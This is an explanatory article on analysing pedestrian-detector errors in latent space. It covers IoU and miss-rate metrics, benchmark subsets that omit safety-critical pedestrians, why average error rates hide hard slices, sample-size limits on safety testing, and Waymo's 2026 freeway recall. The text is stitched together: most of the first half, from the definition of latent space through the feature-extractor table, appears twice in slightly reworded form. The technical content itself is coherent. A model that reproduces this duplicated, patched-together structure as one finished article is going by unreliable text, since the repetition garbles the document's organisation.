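# Error analysis in the latent space of perception networks, and whether latent dimensions can be given meaning for safety

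## What is a latent space, and what does it mean to analyse errors in it?

A perception network is a neural network that turns raw sensor data, here a camera image, into a list of objects and their positions. It has many layers, each of which turns its input into a new set of numbers. The numbers an inner layer produces for an image are the image's latent representation at that layer. They locate the image as a point in the layer's latent space, which is the space of all values those numbers could take. Analysing errors in latent space means collecting the inputs on which the network fails, looking at where their points lie, and trying to describe what neighbouring failures have in common. Engineers who build automated vehicles want these descriptions because they have to argue that the vehicle is safe, which is hard if nobody can name or count the network's failures.

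### From pixels to a box

A car's front camera takes a picture, 2,048 pixels wide and 1,024 high, of a woman crossing the road. Each pixel is three numbers (red, green and blue), so the image contains about 6.3 million numbers. The pedestrian detector described in *Reevaluating the Safety Impact of Inherent Interpretability on Deep Neural Networks* (Feifel, Bonarens and Köster, 2021) takes these as input and passes them through a stack of convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position. The result is a grid a quarter as wide and a quarter as high as the image, or 512 by 256 cells. Each cell holds 256 numbers between 0 and 1. Those 256 numbers are a latent vector, and they encode a patch of the picture around the cell. The whole picture yields 131,072 latent vectors, one per cell.

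The later stages of the detector use only the latent vectors. One branch of the network turns each vector into a score for whether a pedestrian's centre lies in the vector's cell. Another estimates the pedestrian's height from the same vector, and the detector sets the width to 0.41 times the height. A single pedestrian tends to produce high scores in several neighbouring cells, so a last step, non-maximum suppression, keeps the best-scoring box and deletes the ones that overlap it heavily. If even the pedestrian's best score falls below the confidence threshold, the detector reports nothing there, which counts as a miss.

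Some detectors have a latent vector for each candidate object instead of for each place in a grid. In Fast R-CNN, which the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains, a separate step proposes rectangular regions of the image that might contain an object. The network then pools the features inside each region into a block of fixed size and predicts a class and a box from that block.

This means that an individual miss can be placed in latent space only after somebody has found and labelled the pedestrian. In *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors*, Nakaya, Higuchi and Ishida (2026) estimate errors from the features of each predicted box, and they point out that their method cannot assess a missed object, which has no predicted box. A grid detector does compute a latent vector at the spot where the missed woman stands, but an analyst needs a human-drawn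 label to know which cell to look in. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) also rely on labels in *GH-ESD*, where the unit of analysis for a miss is the labelled person.

### Dimensions, directions and regions

A latent vector z = (z₁, z₂, …, z₂₅₆) has 256 coordinates, and each one, such as z₁₇, is a latent dimension. A direction is a weighted mix of coordinates. With weights v₁ to v₂₅₆, an input's position along the direction is v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … + v₂₅₆z₂₅₆. A region is a set of points, such as all those within some distance of a chosen centre. Much of the work on explaining networks concerns directions. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade, 2023) describes the usual approach as tying a concept such as "car" to a single vector in the latent space.

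These notions are easy to confuse, so here is an invented example with two dimensions and 20 pedestrians. Each "o" is a pedestrian the detector found, and each "x" is one it missed.

```
 z2
  |                    +-----------------+
  |                    |   x        x    |
  |    o       o       |   x    o   x    |
  |        o           |        x   o    |
  |                    +-----------------+
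  |    o       o           o
  |        o         x             o
  |    o       o         o             o
  +------------------------------------------ z1
```

Someone might claim that the horizontal axis of this plot represents darkness. They could check this without using the detector's errors, by measuring the brightness of each pedestrian's image and seeing whether it falls steadily from left to right. Someone else might claim that misses cluster in the box at the upper right. They could check this by counting the misses, with no need to measure brightness. Five of the seven pedestrians in the box were missed, compared with one of the 13 outside it.

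Either claim can be true without the other. The pedestrians at the lower right would be just as dark as those in the box, yet the detector found them. The box may hold people in dark clothes at night, people half hidden behind parked cars, or some of each; we can't tell from the plot. Darkness also need not line up with an axis. It might increase along the diagonal, in which case that direction would represent darkness but neither dimension would on its own. In trained networks, single dimensions usually have no fixed meaning, partly for mathematical reasons.

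### Three spaces in which to look

"The latent space" is also ambiguous, because researchers look for errors in three quite different kinds of space.

The most obvious latent space to use is that of the tested network's own layers. *LFA* (2026), for example, trains a monitor on the inner layers of an object detector to flag camera frames in which the detector has missed something. These layers are attractive because they hold the numbers the detector computes with. Some evidence suggests that they also carry information about errors that the final output lacks. Nakaya and colleagues compared an estimator of detection errors that used inner features with one that used only the output and the box, and the inner features improved the identification of errors in 15 of 16 conditions. The gain varied by type of error. It held in all 16 conditions for false alarms on empty background, duplicate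 boxes and badly placed boxes, but in only two for objects given the wrong class. The comparison did not include misses, for the reason given above.

Another option is to use embeddings from a separate model, usually a large one trained on a huge collection of images. An embedding is the latent vector of a whole image or of one cropped object. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) embeds the test images with a vision-language model, subtracts the average embedding of each class so that what remains reflects the surroundings more than the object, clusters the remainders, and has a generative model describe each cluster in words. Such spaces are convenient because similar-looking images tend to lie close together, but the detector being tested plays no part in producing these spaces. Nakaya and colleagues argue that the detector can handle images that are unusual in the other model's space and make errors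 on images that look ordinary there.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, use both the detector's own features and those of a separate model. They take three grids of features from the widely used detector YOLOv8, with 256, 512 and 512 numbers per cell, and one vector of 768 numbers for the whole image from DINO, an image model trained without labels. They train a further network to map both into a common space of 64 dimensions, where a wide angle between the two indicates that the detector has probably missed a person. Rejecting the images flagged this way raised the share of people found in the accepted images from 64.3% to 84.5%. Rejecting images using three scores that measure only how unusual the detector's own features are gave 65.1% to 65.5%. The difference can't be attributed to the choice of space alone, since the first method learned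 from labelled failures and the three scores did not. It does suggest that how unusual an input is poorly predicts whether the detector fails on it.

The remaining kind of latent space belongs to a generative model, such as a variational autoencoder. In a variational autoencoder, an encoder network compresses an image into a short latent vector, and a decoder network rebuilds the image from that vector. Training penalises poor reconstructions. It also has the encoder assign each image a small cloud of vectors, with a mean and a spread for each coordinate, and pushes these clouds towards one standard bell curve, which encourages neighbouring points to decode to similar images. A plain autoencoder is trained without the clouds or the bell curve, so points between the training images may decode to nonsense. With a variational autoencoder, an engineer can shift a point along one coordinate, decode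 it and see what changes in the picture, which helps in naming the coordinate. However, the coordinates describe only images, so to relate them to a detector's errors, someone must run the detector on those images and mark where it fails.

### What counts as an error

A predicted box rarely matches a hand-drawn one exactly, so evaluators measure their overlap with intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. A pedestrian usually counts as found if some predicted box has an IoU above 0.5. This threshold is stricter than it sounds. Suppose the true box is 100 pixels high and 41 wide, and the detector predicts a box of the right size but 14 pixels too far to one side. The IoU is 27/55, or 0.49, so the evaluator records a miss. It also records a false alarm, because the predicted box matches no pedestrian.

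Misses and false alarms trade off against each other through the confidence threshold. Lower it, and the detector finds more people and invents more too. Pedestrian benchmarks compress this trade-off into one number, the log-average miss rate. The evaluator chooses nine rates of false alarms per image, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1, reads off the miss rate MR at each, and takes the geometric mean:

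LAMR = exp( (1/9) · Σ ln MR )

A lower score is better, but the score also depends on which people the test counts. *CityPersons* (2017), which adds pedestrian boxes to the street scenes of the Cityscapes dataset, reports results by default on a "reasonable" subset of people who are at least 50 pixels tall and at most 35% hidden. The evaluation leaves out cyclists and seated people, so detecting one does not count as a mistake.

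The labels also contain errors. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), annotators rechecked samples from four well-known datasets, including all 500 Cityscapes validation images. Their corrected labels cut the rate of overlooked objects by 50% to 72%, depending on the dataset. Some recorded false alarms will therefore be real objects that nobody had labelled, and a cluster of errors in latent space can come from careless annotation.

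### The pedestrians a benchmark leaves out

*Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025; first presented at a workshop in 2022) shows that in some CityPersons scenes the "reasonable" subset omits a pedestrian standing directly in front of the car. The subset relies on box height and a visibility ratio, which are too crude to identify the people the car is about to hit. The researchers, most of them at Opel's parent company Stellantis and the German Aerospace Center, used the Cityscapes labels, which record what every pixel belongs to, to sort the pedestrians again by rule.

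A pedestrian whose pixels fill less than 60% of the bounding box may be occluded. What fills the rest of the box determines whether the case counts as environmental occlusion (a car, a sign, a hedge), crowd occlusion (other people) or ambiguous occlusion (both). Everyone else counts as clearly visible and goes into the foreground or the background, with the boundary based on braking distance. At 30 km/h, with 0.4 seconds of processing time and a slippery road, the car needs about 22 metres to stop, and an adult 1.7 metres tall at that distance is about 190 pixels high in these images. Under these rules, the validation set contains 348 foreground pedestrians, 1,269 in the background, 364 with environmental occlusion, 438 in crowds and 130 ambiguous cases.

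False alarms also fall into three categories. A scale error is a box with its centre in the right place but the wrong size. A localisation error is a box that lies close to a real pedestrian but doesn't match it. The rest are ghost detections, boxes unrelated to any pedestrian, which could make a car brake unnecessarily.

With the categories in place, the filtered miss rate is just the miss rate within one of them: missed foreground pedestrians, say, divided by all foreground pedestrians. Averaging it over the nine operating points as before gives a filtered log-average miss rate. A further variant fixes the operating points by ghost detections per image and disregards the milder false alarms. Feifel and colleagues trained 44 detectors, 11 for each of four feature extractors (the part of the network that produces the latent vectors), and got these average scores, in per cent:

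| Feature extractor | Reasonable subset | Foreground | Foreground, counting only ghosts as false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0 | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1 | 3.8 | 1.6 |

The extractor with the worst benchmark score ranks second in the foreground, and the one with the second-best score ranks last when only ghosts count as false alarms. The foreground confidence intervals overlap a lot, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact order.

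## What is a latent space, and what does it mean to analyse errors in it?

A perception network is a neural network that turns raw sensor data, here a camera image, into a list of objects and their positions. It does this through many layers of computation, each of which transforms its input into a new set of numbers. The numbers at one of these inner layers are the image's latent representation, and the space of all the values they could take is that layer's latent space. Each image is one point in that space. Analysing errors in latent space means collecting the images on which the network fails, looking at where their points lie, and trying to describe what neighbouring failures have in common. Engineers who build automated vehicles want these descriptions because they have to argue that the vehicle is safe, which is hard to do when they cannot name or count the network's failures.

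### From pixels to a box

A car's front camera takes a picture, 2,048 pixels wide and 1,024 high, of a woman crossing the road. Each pixel is three numbers (red, green and blue), so a pedestrian detector starts from about 6.3 million numbers. The detector described in *Reevaluating the Safety Impact of Inherent Interpretability on Deep Neural Networks* (Feifel, Bonarens and Köster, 2021) passes the image through a stack of convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position. The result is a grid a quarter as wide and a quarter as high as the image, or 512 by 256 cells. Each cell holds 256 numbers between 0 and 1, which together form a latent vector that encodes a patch of the picture around the cell. The whole picture yields 131,072 latent vectors.

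The later stages of the detector use only the latent vectors. One branch of the network turns each vector into a score for whether a pedestrian's centre lies in that vector's cell. Another branch estimates the pedestrian's height from the same vector, and the detector sets the width to 0.41 times the height. One pedestrian often produces high scores in several neighbouring cells, so a final step called non-maximum suppression keeps the best-scoring box and deletes the ones that overlap it heavily. If a pedestrian's best score is below the confidence threshold, the detector reports nothing there, which is called a miss.

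Some detectors have a latent vector for each candidate object instead of each place in a grid. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains one such design, Fast R-CNN, in which a separate step proposes rectangular regions of the image that might contain an object. The network then pools the features inside each region into a block of fixed size and predicts a class and a box from that block.

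An analyst can place an individual miss in latent space only if somebody has already found and labelled the pedestrian. In *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors*, Nakaya, Higuchi and Ishida (2026) estimate errors from the features of each predicted box, and they point out that their method cannot handle a missed object because it has no predicted box. A grid detector does compute a latent vector at a missed pedestrian's location, but the analyst needs a human-drawn label to know which cell to look in. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also relies on labels, using the labelled person as the unit of analysis for a miss.

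### Dimensions, directions and regions

In a latent vector z = (z₁, z₂, …, z₂₅₆), a latent dimension is one coordinate, such as z₁₇. A direction is a weighted mix of coordinates. With weights v₁ to v₂₅₆, an input's position along the direction is v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … + v₂₅₆z₂₅₆. A region is a set of points, such as all those within some distance of a chosen centre. Much of the work on explaining networks concerns directions. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade, 2023) describes the usual approach as tying a concept such as "car" to a single vector in the latent space.

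These notions are easy to confuse, so here is an invented example with two dimensions and 20 pedestrians. An "o" marks a pedestrian the detector found, and an "x" marks one it missed.

```
 z2
  |                    +-----------------+
  |                    |   x        x    |
  |    o       o       |   x    o   x    |
  |        o           |        x   o    |
  |                    +-----------------+
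  |    o       o           o
  |        o         x             o
  |    o       o         o             o
  +------------------------------------------ z1
```

Someone might claim that the horizontal axis of this plot means darkness, or that misses gather in the box at the upper right. These claims need different evidence. Checking the first requires measuring the brightness of each pedestrian's image and seeing whether it falls steadily from left to right, which can be done without knowing which pedestrians the detector missed. Checking the second requires only counting. Five of the seven pedestrians in the box are misses, compared with one of the 13 outside it.

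Either claim can be true while the other is false, and even if both are true, darkness may not be why the detector fails. The pedestrians at the lower right would be just as dark as those in the box, and the detector found them. The box might hold people in dark clothes at night, people half hidden behind parked cars, or some of each, and the plot doesn't show which. Darkness also might not line up with an axis. It might increase along the diagonal, in which case that direction would mean darkness but neither dimension would on its own. In trained networks, single dimensions usually have no fixed meaning, for reasons that are partly mathematical.

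### Three spaces in which to look

"The latent space" is also ambiguous, because researchers look for errors in three quite different kinds of space.

The most obvious latent space to use is the tested network's own layers. *LFA* (2026), for example, trains a monitor on the inner layers of an object detector to flag camera frames in which the detector has missed something. The detector computes with the values in these layers, and they seem to carry information about errors that the final output lacks. Nakaya and colleagues compared an estimator of detection errors that used inner features with one that used only the output and the box. The one with inner features identified errors better in 15 of 16 conditions. When the errors were split by type, it did better in all 16 conditions for false alarms on empty background, duplicate boxes and badly placed boxes, but in only two for objects given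 the wrong class. The comparison did not include misses, for the reason above.

Another option is to use embeddings from a separate model, usually a large one trained on a huge collection of images. An embedding is the latent vector of a whole image or of one cropped object. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) embeds the test images with a vision-language model, subtracts the average embedding of each class so that what remains has more to do with the surroundings than with the object, clusters the remainders, and has a generative model describe each cluster in words. Such spaces are convenient because similar-looking images tend to lie close together, but the tested detector plays no part in producing them. As Nakaya and colleagues argue, the detector can correctly handle an image that is unusual in the other model's space, and it can fail on images that look ordinary there.

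*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) uses both. It takes three grids of features from the widely used detector YOLOv8, with 256, 512 and 512 numbers per cell, and one vector of 768 numbers for the whole image from DINO, an image model trained without labels. It trains another network to map both into a shared 64-dimensional space, where a wide angle between the two indicates that the detector has probably missed a person. Rejecting the images flagged this way raised the share of people found in the accepted images from 64.3% to 84.5%. Three scores that measure only how unusual the detector's own features are reached 65.1% to 65.5%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of space, because the better method learned from labelled failures and the three scores did not. But it does suggest that how unusual an input is poorly predicts whether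 the detector will fail on it.

The remaining kind is the space of a generative model, such as a variational autoencoder. In a variational autoencoder, an encoder network compresses an image into a short latent vector, and a decoder network rebuilds the image from that vector. Training penalises poor reconstructions. The encoder also assigns each image a small cloud of vectors, defined by a mean and a spread for each coordinate, and training pushes these clouds towards one standard bell curve. This encourages neighbouring points to decode to similar images. An engineer can then shift a point along one coordinate, decode it, and see what changes in the picture, which helps in naming the coordinate. A plain autoencoder has no clouds or bell curve, so points between the training images may decode to nonsense. In both cases the coordinates describe images, and they carry no information about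 the detector until someone runs it on those images and marks the errors.

### What counts as an error

A predicted box almost never matches a hand-drawn one to the pixel, so evaluators measure overlap with intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. A pedestrian usually counts as found if some predicted box reaches an IoU above 0.5. Even a box of exactly the right size can fail this test. If the true box is 100 pixels high and 41 wide, and the predicted box is the same size but 14 pixels too far to one side, the IoU is 27/55, or 0.49. The evaluator then records a miss, and also a false alarm because the predicted box matches no pedestrian.

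Misses and false alarms trade off against each other through the confidence threshold. Lower it, and the detector finds more people but also reports more who are not there. Pedestrian benchmarks compress this trade-off into one number, the log-average miss rate. The evaluator chooses nine rates of false alarms per image, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1, reads off the miss rate MR at each, and takes the geometric mean:

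LAMR = exp( (1/9) · Σ ln MR )

A lower score is better, but the score also depends on which people the test counts. *CityPersons* (2017), which adds pedestrian boxes to the street scenes of the Cityscapes dataset, reports results by default on a "reasonable" subset of people who are at least 50 pixels tall and at most 35% hidden. The evaluation leaves out cyclists and seated people, so detecting one does not count as a mistake.

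The labels also contain errors. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) checks the labels of four well-known datasets, including all 500 Cityscapes validation images. Its corrected labels cut the rate of overlooked objects by 50% to 72%, depending on the dataset. Some recorded false alarms will therefore be real objects that nobody had labelled, and careless annotation can produce a cluster of apparent errors in latent space.

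### The pedestrians a benchmark leaves out

*Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025; first presented at a workshop in 2022) shows a CityPersons scene in which the "reasonable" subset omits a pedestrian standing directly in front of the car. The subset relies on box height and a visibility ratio, which are too crude to pick out the people most at risk. The researchers, most of them at Opel's parent company Stellantis and the German Aerospace Center, used the pixel-level labels of Cityscapes, which record what each pixel belongs to, to sort the pedestrians again by rule.

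A pedestrian is a candidate for occlusion if their own pixels fill less than 60% of the bounding box. Depending on what fills the rest, the case is classed as environmental occlusion (a car, a sign, a hedge), crowd occlusion (other people) or ambiguous occlusion (both). All other pedestrians count as clearly visible and are split into foreground and background. The border between these two groups is based on braking distance. At 30 km/h, with 0.4 seconds of processing time and a slippery road, the car needs about 22 metres to stop, and at that distance an adult 1.7 metres tall is about 190 pixels high in these images. The validation set contains 348 foreground pedestrians, 1,269 in the background, 364 with environmental occlusion, 438 with crowd occlusion and 130 with ambiguous occlusion.

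False alarms also fall into categories. A scale error is a box that is centred correctly but has the wrong size, and a localisation error is a box that lies close to a real pedestrian but does not match it. The remaining false alarms are ghost detections, which are unrelated to any pedestrian and could make a car brake unnecessarily.

With the categories in place, the filtered miss rate is just the miss rate within one of them: missed foreground pedestrians, say, divided by all foreground pedestrians. Averaging it over the nine operating points as before gives a filtered log-average miss rate. A further variant fixes the operating points by ghost detections per image and disregards the milder false alarms. Feifel and colleagues trained 44 detectors, 11 for each of four feature extractors (the part of the network that produces the latent vectors), and got these average scores, in per cent:

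| Feature extractor | Reasonable subset | Foreground | Foreground, counting only ghosts as false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0 | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1 | 3.8 | 1.6 |

The extractor with the worst benchmark score ranks second in the foreground, and the one with the second-best benchmark score ranks last when only ghosts count as false alarms. Several of the confidence intervals overlap, so the exact order is uncertain. The evidence is stronger that the benchmark score closely tracks performance on background pedestrians but only loosely tracks performance on foreground pedestrians, because most people in the "reasonable" subset are distant.

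The average also obscures performance at the setting a safety engineer would care about most. With the confidence threshold at 0.01, 37 of the 44 detectors found every foreground pedestrian in the validation set, and the other seven missed one each. But when each detector's threshold was set to minimise its foreground misses, even the detector with the fewest ghost detections produced 0.48 per image.

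One objection to the rules is that they use pixel height as a stand-in for distance. A child 1.1 metres tall reaches 190 pixels only within about 14 metres, so a child 20 metres ahead is classed as background. Feifel's doctoral thesis, *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks* (2025), fixes this by using measured distance, with borders at 24 and 48 metres for speeds of 30 and 50 km/h. Researchers disagree more deeply about occlusion. Feifel and his co-authors reserve "safety-critical" for people in clear view, while Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, gives his highest risk weight to pedestrians whom vehicles may be hiding, because they can step out suddenly. Both positions are sensible, and test data cannot settle which one to adopt.

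### From a region to a safety argument

Three terms connect this analysis to safety work. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to function. For example, Fraunhofer's *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic* suggests limiting a detector to people who are between 50 and 250 centimetres tall, three to fifty metres away and less than half hidden. A slice is a subset of the data whose members share some property, such as night scenes. A safety argument is a structured case that the remaining risk is acceptable, with evidence for each claim.

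Zhang and colleagues give the standard formal definition of an error slice. A subset S qualifies if its average error exceeds the overall average by more than some chosen threshold τ:

E[error | S] − E[error] > τ

The box in the toy plot easily meets the definition, with a miss rate of 71% against 30% overall, but the definition does not require anyone to be able to say what the members of S have in common. By contrast, *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) reports that several detectors trained on CityPersons miss people seen from the side more often than people seen from the front or back. From this, an engineer knows which images to collect, and an assessor can check whether the new test set contains enough of them. Neither could do so if told only that the errors are in "the upper right of the plot". Can a region where errors gather be described well enough to act on it and base an argument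 on it?

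## Why is a good average error rate not enough?

The simplest safety argument from data doesn't use the latent space. An engineer draws pedestrians at random from the operational design domain, runs the detector on them and counts the misses. A standard formula turns the count into an upper bound on the true miss rate, and the engineer accepts the detector if the bound is below some tolerable level. This method works well for inspecting batches of screws in a factory but less well for pedestrian detectors, because a single rate doesn't show which people the detector misses, and because nobody can draw a random sample of the roads a car will drive on.

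### One rate, many slices

Suppose the pedestrians in the ODD are divided into slices so that each person belongs to exactly one. If slice k contains a share wₖ of all pedestrians, and the detector misses a fraction pₖ of them, the overall miss rate is

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … = Σ wₖpₖ

Take an invented detector that misses 1% of the people in an easy slice, which holds 95% of pedestrians, and 20% of the people in a hard slice, which holds the other 5%. The hard slice might be people in dark clothes at night. Then

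p = 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.0095 + 0.0100 = 0.0195

The average miss rate of 1.95% is close to the rate in the easy slice. But the detector misses pedestrians in the hard slice at ten times the average rate, and that slice accounts for slightly more than half of all misses even though it contains only 5% of pedestrians.

The average can even improve while the hard slice gets worse. If retraining lowers the detector's miss rate from 1% to 0.5% in the easy slice but raises it from 20% to 25% in the hard one, the average drops to about 1.7%. Anyone comparing the two versions by their average would pick the retrained one.

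How the misses are spread over time also matters, since a car's camera records the same person in many frames. A 20% miss rate could mean that the detector misses each person in one frame out of five, at random. Five misses in a row would then happen about once in 3,000 sequences of five frames. Or it could mean that the detector never finds one person in five, in which case five misses in a row happen for a fifth of the people. The rate per frame is the same in both cases, but the second detector is far more dangerous. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) therefore suggests limiting the number of successive errors or requiring that errors be spread evenly across kinds of input.

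### Why a measured rate is only a stand-in

Burton, a safety engineer at a Fraunhofer institute in Munich, starts from a kind of contract. Whenever an input meets certain assumptions (the pedestrian is within some distance, say, and not too heavily occluded), the system's output must meet certain guarantees. Nobody can prove this for every possible image, so he replaces it with a condition on probabilities:

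P(guarantees hold | assumptions hold) ≥ AC

Here AC is the acceptance criterion, the lowest success rate anyone is prepared to tolerate. The probability depends on the operating distribution, which gives the chance of meeting each possible input on the road. As Burton points out, nobody can ever characterise this distribution perfectly for something as complex as automated driving. Engineers can compute only a measured failure rate:

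λ = (failing inputs in the sample) / (all inputs in the sample)

Every sampled input has the same weight in λ, however often similar inputs occur on the road. So λ matches the real failure rate only if the sample contains easy and hard cases in the same proportions as the road.

In the invented example, suppose that only 2% of the test pedestrians belong to the hard slice. The measured error rate is 1.38%, but on a road where the hard slice makes up the original 5%, the rate is 1.95%. In a northern winter, when the hard slice might grow to 15%, the rate would be 3.85%. The detector is the same in all three cases, and the rate changes only because the share of hard pedestrians does.

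Engineers who know the slices can measure the miss rate in each one and then weight the results for whatever road they have in mind. They don't need the weights to show that the overall rate is below some limit. If the rate in every slice is below that limit, the overall rate is too, for any mix of pedestrians, because a weighted average never exceeds the largest value in it. But this only works if the miss rate within each slice is fairly even and the slices cover the whole ODD, since a slice that nobody thought of has no measured rate.

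Burton's causal model describes how such gaps lead to accidents. For example, the developers may know too little about the streets where the car will drive, and so collect no training images of people pushing handcarts. This is the cause. As a result, the network generalises poorly to such people, which is an insufficiency in the network. It leads to an error only under a triggering condition, such as someone with a handcart crossing in front of the car. The error is that the network reports an empty road. If no later stage of the software corrects this, perhaps by comparing the camera image with radar, the system fails and the car keeps driving.

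A test of the whole system counts only the failures at the end of this chain. Whether the failure rate will be similar on other roads depends on the earlier links. Burton therefore argues that measured failure rates will typically not be enough on their own, and that a safety case should combine them with evidence about the model's insufficiencies and the measures against them.

Safeguards also work less well in some slices than in others. Suppose a radar check catches 90% of the camera's misses in the easy slice but only 50% in the hard one, because the hard slice includes people standing close to parked cars. The share of pedestrians whom both systems miss is 0.95 × 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.5, or about 0.6%. An engineer who assumed that the check catches 90% everywhere would calculate about 0.2%.

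### A fleet with a good average

A recent case shows how much an average can leave out. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Per mile, they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas (0.67 per million miles, compared with 3.77) and 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

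*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), also found a large benefit. Over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024, the cars had 68% fewer crashes of the sort that people would typically report to the police. The result varies a lot by city. The crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. In Waymo's own figures for injury crashes, the reduction is larger in San Francisco (90%) than in Phoenix (71%). The two analyses don't contradict each other, because they count different crashes over different periods, but they show that the weakest slice under one definition of failure may look strong under another.

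On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The department called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo had already recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June because their software had failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones, and the November incidents happened after the company had taken corrective action. After the ban, Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

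By the end of the month the company had recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars over the closures. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. Waymo kept the cars off freeways while it worked on a permanent fix.

No one could have learned of this failure from the 82% figure, because Waymo compares crash rates only on surface streets. It has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison, so freeways have a weight of zero in the slice formula. Even if freeways had counted, the 11 incidents would not have changed the injury rate, because they injured nobody. People drive into closed lanes too, so the incidents don't prove that the cars are worse than human drivers on freeways. But they show that a fleet can have an excellent crash record while repeatedly making a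 mistake that the record doesn't include.

The reports do not trace the incidents to a latent representation, or establish whether the cars failed to perceive the closures or perceived them and planned badly. But the case does illustrate the practical value of a named slice. Waymo could switch off freeway driving because everyone knows what a freeway is and maps show where they are. Burton lists this kind of restriction on the operating context among the measures open to designers. Here it meant giving up every freeway ride to avoid the closed lanes. A ban on closed lanes alone would have ruled out far fewer rides, but the cars would have had to recognise those lanes reliably, which they may have failed to do in these incidents.

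### Why not test every combination?

Testing a detector on every combination of properties that could matter would require too many tests, even if the detector never failed one.

If the true miss rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a single miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

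p ≈ 3/n

If the detector misses none of 300 pedestrians, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below about 1%. Feifel and colleagues tested on 348 foreground pedestrians. Even if these were a random sample of pedestrians on the road, detecting all of them would only show, at the same confidence, that the miss rate is below about 0.9%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 pedestrians with no misses, or about 47,000 with one miss.

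Now suppose that nine yes/no properties matter, such as whether it is dark, whether it is raining, and whether the person is a child. They define 2⁹ = 512 combinations, or cells, and the engineer wants the bound of 1 in 10,000 in each. That takes 512 × 30,000 samples, or about 15 million. Each further property doubles the number:

| Yes/no properties | Cells | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 960,000 |
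| 9 | 512 | 15 million |
| 15 | 32,768 | 983 million |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 31 billion |

These figures are optimistic. The formula requires independent trials, but successive video frames are not independent. A camera running at 30 frames per second records 30,000 frames in under 17 minutes, but they may show only a few dozen people. With so many cells, some can also pass the test by chance. If the true miss rate were exactly 1 in 10,000 in all 512 cells, about 26 would pass. To be 95% confident that no cell above the limit passes, the engineer would need about 92,000 samples in each, or 47 million in total.

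Rare cells are even harder to fill. If each of the nine properties holds for one pedestrian in ten, independently of the others, then only about one pedestrian in 1,900 has three particular properties and lacks the other six. Collecting 30,000 pedestrians for that cell by ordinary driving would mean recording about 56 million people. Staged scenes and synthetic images can fill such cells faster, but the engineer has to show that the detector treats them like real ones.

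Waymo has a similar problem with real crashes. Its 271 million miles are still too few for a statistical comparison of fatal crashes alone, and the company warns that splitting the miles into smaller groups reduces statistical power.

If only the total number of accidents mattered, rare cells wouldn't need such a strict bound, as long as they stayed rare. A cell with one pedestrian in 100,000 adds at most 1 in 100,000 to the overall miss rate, even if the detector misses everyone in it. But a combination that is rare across a country can be common on one street, such as the road outside a school for blind children. The people in a rare cell also bear all of its risk, however few they are. How much extra risk a small group may bear is a question of policy and can't be calculated from the formula.

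Other areas of engineering have much stricter limits than 1 in 10,000. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) contrasts the 5% error rate that counts as excellent on ImageNet, an image classification benchmark, with the failure rates below one in a billion that existing practice allows for in critical subsystems. By the same formula, showing a rate that low through testing alone would take three billion trials without a failure. According to the report, it is essentially impossible to close this gap through statistical learning alone.

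### The appeal of a compact space

Engineers would need far fewer samples if they could merge cells that the detector handles similarly. For example, rain might make no difference in daylight, and clothing might matter only at night. If the 512 cells could be merged into 40 groups, 1.2 million samples would be enough for the same bound. But engineers would need a way to find these groups without first testing all the cells.

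According to the National Academies report, camera data has so many dimensions that every image is far from every other when compared pixel by pixel, which makes it hard even to define what a dataset covers. Similar images tend to lie closer together in a latent space, so an engineer can look for groups there without deciding beforehand which properties matter. Some researchers also estimate failure probabilities from cells of the latent space.

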